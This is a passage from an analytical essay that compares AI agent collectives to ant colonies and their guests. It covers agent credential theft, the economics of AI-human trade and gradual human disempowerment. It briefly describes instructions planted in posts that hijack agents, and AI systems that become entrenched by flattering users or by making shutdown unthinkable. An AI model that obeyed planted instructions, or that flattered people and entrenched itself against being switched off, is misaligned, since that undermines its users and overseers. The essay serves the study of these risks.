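Outsiders can still steal credentials, much as *Sceptobius* beetles take hydrocarbons from ants. Moltbook's agents proved their identity to the site by sending access tokens, which are secret strings. Tokens are weaker than signatures because anyone who obtains one can reuse it. Wiz found about 1.5 million of them exposed, and an attacker could have used them to take over any account on the site until Moltbook fixed the flaw. The owner of a stolen token still has a copy and may not notice the theft. A stolen credential stops working once it is cancelled or expires, just as a silverfish's borrowed odour fades when it is away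 from the ants.

A valid credential also doesn't show who is using it or what they intend. Its owner can lend it to a person. An outsider can also plant instructions in a post, and an agent that reads and follows them will still pass every identity check. Likewise, the *Lasius* workers that killed their own queen were genuine members of the colony. To catch such cases, a group would have to watch what its members did as well as check their credentials.

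Current proposals for agent identity generally give each agent an identifier that others can check and link it to whoever is responsible for the agent. Meta, which agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, has described its interest in these terms. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote of a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Such a system would admit an agent because of its link to a person or company, and would treat another copy of the same model without that link as an outsider.

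## Whether people would be partners, mimics or prey among AI collectives

In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. In *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise within the novel, a scholar argues that machines are evolving and may come to rule people. He says that so many parasites live in a man's body that the man may be only "another kind of ant-heap", and wonders whether man could become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

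Butler's image combines two kinds of guest. Ants tickle aphids to get food from them, while rove beetles stroke ants to get fed and give back little or nothing. People living among AI collectives might resemble either guest, or they might be prey. They could be partners whom the group tends for what they provide, or mimics whom it tolerates because it doesn't recognise them as outsiders.

Butler had already made a case for partnership in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he saw that this argument was weak because machines might one day reproduce without help, and people would be eager to make that possible. He ends the letter by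 calling for the destruction of every machine.

### Would AI systems trade with people?

People who expect powerful AI to be dangerous sometimes say that it would not trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, replied that they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to cracks in walls. We can't get this work by force, since killing ants would get us only dirt and crumbs.

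Grace estimated what such work might cost. A colony of a million ants, each eating 2 milligrams of food a day, eats 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. That is probably more than the weight of crumbs dropped on the floor of a small cafeteria each day, so a colony paid $5 a day could keep the floor clean for less than a human cleaner would charge.

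Grace thinks we can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything, and they may be unable to keep a promise. Even a simple message, such as an offer of a plate of honey for leaving the house, would help both sides and let us stop poisoning them. AI systems can already talk to us, so this obstacle would not arise between them and people.

Ants and aphids exchange food and protection without language, because each already behaves in a way that suits the other. Language matters when two parties want to arrange something new, so it would help people find new ways to be useful to AI systems, but only if they had something to offer. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She still expects people to have niche uses for a while, and points out that even someone with no useful skills can agree to move out of the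 way.

A commenter on her essay replied that human bodies and brains are the best equipment for very few goals. An AI that kept people only as equipment would therefore phase them out once it had something better. The commenter also doubted that AI would still need people for long once it was strong enough to take control. Another objected that AI currently depends on people for everything, and that nobody had explained how it would end this dependence.

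Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also doubts that people would be partners. He considers the main ways cooperation evolves. Reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects help back, lasts only while people can benefit AI systems. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens offer them so little in return. Selection between groups would not protect people either, since a group of only AI systems would outcompete a mixed group unless the humans added something. Animals also help their relatives, but this is unlikely to extend to AI systems helping people, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI.

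This is a good argument against relying on usefulness alone. It is weaker in assuming that natural selection will shape AI systems, since developers and customers can still choose systems that treat people well. Hendrycks expects competition to erode that choice, because companies that accept less scrupulous systems will beat those that don't. How far this happens depends on law and on what buyers demand, and we can't predict either from the comparison with animals.

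### Comparative advantage

An AI collective could be better than people at everything and still gain by trading with them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. What matters is how much of one kind of work each side gives up to do another. In this invented example, an AI agent and a person can both produce designs and carry out repairs:

| Worker | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up per repair |
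|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The agent is a hundred times as productive as the person at designing and ten times as productive at repairs. In an hour the person can do five repairs, which would take the agent 6 minutes. If the person does them, the agent can spend those 6 minutes producing ten designs. The collective gains if it pays the person less than the value of ten designs. The person gains if the payment is worth more than the one design he or she could produce alone in that hour.

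So there is room for a bargain, but it may not be enough to live on. The collective won't pay a person more than it would cost to have an agent do the same repairs:

highest hourly wage = (person's repairs per hour ÷ agent's repairs per hour) × cost of running the agent for an hour

In this example the highest wage is a tenth of the agent's hourly cost. Suppose a person needs to earn $5 an hour to cover food and housing:

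| Cost of running the agent for an hour | Highest wage for a person | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | Yes |
| $50 | $5 | Just |
| $10 | $1 | No |

Both sides can still gain from trade in the last row, because a dollar is better than nothing. But the person can't survive on that dollar. Cheaper computing and faster agents both lower the highest wage. Living costs may also rise if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

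Dealing with people takes time, which has to be counted just as the effort of tending is in the rule for keeping or eating aphids. The person's hour of work saves the agent 6 minutes. If the agent needs longer than that to explain the job and check the result, the person isn't worth hiring, even for free.

Working horses lost their place in much this way. They could pull as well as ever, but tractors and lorries did the work so cheaply that a horse's labour was no longer worth the cost of its feed and stabling. Butler had used the horse as his example of an animal that people treat well because they need it, but within a century of his letter, engines had replaced most working horses in Britain.

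Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares and vote for pensions. Those who own property or receive money from the state can live well even if nobody needs their work. They then depend on others continuing to respect those rights, so they are no longer like aphids, which ants keep for their honeydew.

Rising wages would not show that human work is safe either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple economy in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. One possible explanation is that automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable until too many people are competing for too few of them. The model is simplified and should not be read as a forecast.

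### How long would people stay useful?

Butler thought that machines would depend on people until the machines could reproduce. The nearest modern equivalent to machine reproduction is AI research, in which people and existing AI systems develop new systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

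Two figures are too few to predict how quickly the rest will follow. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in about February 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On a standard S-shaped curve through the same two figures, the share would already be about 92% in February 2027. It could also stall well below 100% if AI does the remaining work badly.

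Anthropic made the estimate using ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. A person who supervises many projects may do less of the work on each and still be essential to all of them, so the share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much would get done without people.

Other evidence suggests that people still contribute the most to deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude decided most of how to carry them out. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise made people more useful partners, at least in that period.

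But planning may not remain a human speciality. Anthropic also compared how Claude and its researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes this both as choosing a better step and as matching the researcher's judgement, which are different achievements. Either way, Claude improved at choosing next steps, a task people might have expected to keep for themselves.

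METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much this help speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

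The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR also explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

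Faster research is compatible with partnership, because people may be getting more done with AI's help. It also brings forward the time when AI may no longer need people's help with research. But AI also depends on people to build and repair power stations, chip factories and data centres, and to mine the materials for them. An AI collective that could design its successor without human help would still need people until machines could do this work too.

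### Could people pass unnoticed?

People have already posed as AI agents on Moltbook, but that site did little to check who was posting. A group with proper checks would be much harder to enter. A person would need a valid credential, and would have to keep up with the other members and write and act enough like them to avoid suspicion.

Speed alone could reveal a person among AI agents. According to Hendrycks, computer chips work at least a million times as fast as nerve cells, so to an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person, each second of human thought would seem to last about 11 days. The gap is smaller for current models, which can take seconds or minutes to answer, but a person reading and typing replies would still soon fall behind a group of agents that exchange messages day and night.

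The obvious solution is to let an AI model write the replies. The model would then be the mimic, and the person who owns it would collect whatever it obtained. This could work as long as the model kept acting for its owner. But a person who can enter the group only through a model depends on that model, much as *Sceptobius* depends on ants for its odour.

Mimicry is most likely to work when the group has little reason to look closely. Army ants rarely attack their smallest guests, and under the threshold model, tolerating a rare, harmless intruder can be better than risking the rejection of members. A person who used a tiny amount of a large group's computing power might use less than the search needed to find them. AI collectives might also contain many old accounts and programs whose purpose nobody remembers, and an outsider could hide among them.

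How long the disguise lasted would depend on how often the group changed its checks. Suppose the group introduces a new check every *T* days, and the outsider needs *d* days to learn how to pass it. If *d* is less than *T*, the outsider can remain inside for this share of the time:

share of time inside = 1 − d / T

If a group changed its check every 100 days and an outsider needed 10 days to pass each new one, the outsider would be inside 90% of the time. If the group changed its check every 20 days, this would fall to 50%, and if it did so every 10 days or more often, the outsider would never get in. Ants change their colony odour too, but inherited changes take many generations, which gives butterflies time to evolve a closer match. Hendrycks expects AI systems to be able to adapt in hours, and an operator can send a new check to every agent at once.

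AI could speed up the outsider as well. If it made both sides ten times as fast, *d* and *T* would shrink by the same factor, and the share of time the outsider spends inside would stay the same. Mimicry could therefore last if outsiders had AI as capable as the group's, but people with weaker systems would fall behind.

Two other differences favour the hosts. A computer system can keep records of everything its members did, whereas a worker ant can't smell last week's visitor again. A new check of those records could expose outsiders who had passed all the old ones. A group that discovers one disguise can also look for it everywhere, but ants that catch a beetle don't warn other colonies.

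Mimicry also works only for small numbers. At Danoff-Burg's ratio of about one guest per 5,000 ants, eight billion people would need about 40 trillion AI agents to hide among. A few people might live for a time by taking what they need from AI collectives unnoticed, but most of humanity could not, because its farms and cities use too much land and energy to escape notice.

### Consumed, displaced or ignored

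A predator gains something from its victim, as a *P. arion* caterpillar does when it grows by eating ant larvae. A competitor can do as much damage by taking the food or space the victim needs, without gaining anything from the victim itself. A large animal can also harm a small one by accident, without using it or competing with it.

People would be poor prey in the literal sense because, as Butler remarked, machines cannot eat us as we eat sheep. But AI systems could take people's money, property, attention and labour by fraud or manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI-made entertainment and conversation exploit human weaknesses so effectively that people spend their energy on goals useful to the AI systems. This would resemble predation, or the way some guests get ants to feed them, more closely than an armed attack would. The exploitation would last only while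 people had something worth taking.

Displacement is the more general danger because people could be displaced even if they had nothing worth taking. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without an attack or a plan among AI systems to seize power. In the United States, wages and other pay for work have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore matter both as workers and as customers. If AI replaced their labour, they would lose income, and businesses would have less reason to provide what people need.

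Governments would change for similar reasons. They rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep some of their support. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI systems would need its citizens less. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, so people might find it harder to make up for lost wages through voting.

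Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs. The outcome depends partly on whether the economy grows faster than the human share of it shrinks. Suppose the economy is now 100 units and people receive all of it. If AI grows the economy to 1,000 units and people keep 20%, they have 200 units and are twice as rich. If they keep 5%, they have 50 units and are half as rich.

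People whose incomes doubled could still be worse off if the things they need became scarce. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making goods that only people use. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to survive. It classes this risk as unintentional and caused by many AI systems rather than one. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Checking each AI system for hostile intentions would miss the problem, because it can arise without them.

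This kind of loss can be complete. The large blue butterfly died out in Britain when changes in grazing removed the ant it needed, though nobody had set out to eliminate it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares people in such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits people's lack of control, but farms feed cattle because they can sell the meat or milk. People who provided nothing would be closer to wild animals on land that a farmer wants to plough, unless someone chose to support them for other reasons.

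The process might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But AI depends on stable societies. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or unrest that closes factories and data centres, and this might halt the process while people could still regain control. Such a disruption might also cause a great deal of suffering, so it would not necessarily leave people better off.

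Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that people may not be able to coordinate in time, because firms and countries that resist AI will lose out to those that don't. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger. One early test is the share of income that goes to workers. The argument would be much weaker if that share stayed near 60% while AI did more and more of the work, and much stronger if it fell steeply and governments didn't replace the lost income.

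The mildest possibility is that AI collectives would ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants. Many ants do well in gardens and under pavements. But being ignored is safe only while the larger party leaves enough room, since a builder who has nothing against ants will still pour concrete over a nest.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the beetles and aphids that live with ants, people build the AI systems they would live among, and can decide what to train them to do, who owns them and when to switch them off. At present the roles are in some ways reversed, with AI systems as the newcomers and human society as the host. Hendrycks describes AI systems that might spread by telling their users what they want to hear, or by becoming so deeply involved in daily operations that nobody dares to switch them off. Ant guests also please their hosts and become hard to remove. The comparison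 may therefore be more useful today for thinking about how AI systems could become entrenched in human society. People would begin to be in the position of the guests if AI systems controlled the development of their successors.

Ant guests such as beetles have also had millions of years to adapt, while people have lived with capable language models for only a few years. People don't need to wait for evolution, because they can pass laws, learn new skills and warn one another. But AI systems can also change far faster than ants can, so the beetles' success is weak evidence of what people could manage in a decade.

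The guests that biologists study are also a selected sample. If a thousand lineages of beetle had tried to live with ants and ten had succeeded, a biologist opening nests today would find only those ten. Each would have an effective way of getting food or avoiding attack, so living with ants would look easier than it is. Nobody knows how many lineages failed. Biologists can therefore learn from ant nests which strategies are possible, but not how likely a newcomer is to survive.

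Tended animals are not necessarily well off, either. Ants protect aphids from predators but also bite off their wings and eat many of their young. Biologists count the arrangement as a success for the aphids if they leave more descendants, however short or restricted their lives are. Butler thought farm animals benefited from being raised for food, because people looked after them, but few people who have seen an industrial farm would agree. Hendrycks says we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. A large, secure human population under the care of AI could still have lost the freedom to decide how to live.

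Finally, an AI might value people for their own sake. As far as anyone can tell, ants have nothing like this, and they keep or eat an aphid depending only on which benefits the colony more. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to support them after they stopped being useful. This might take only a small share of its resources. If the economy grew to a thousand times its present size, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take about a thousandth of it, though land and energy on Earth could not grow in the same way.

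Developers can try to train concern for people into AI systems. Degroot (2026) argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* that people should also consider what they owe to intelligent machines, and that doing so could help the two share the world. Ants would not reward an aphid for kindness, but AI systems might respond to good treatment by treating people well in return, depending on what they learn from it.

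It would be risky to assume that AI systems will become kind simply because they become intelligent. Hendrycks points out that this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them. What an AI cared about would matter as much as whether it cared at all. An AI that aimed to create as much pleasure as possible might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds. One that strictly followed rules against lying and killing might leave people alive but do nothing to help them flourish.
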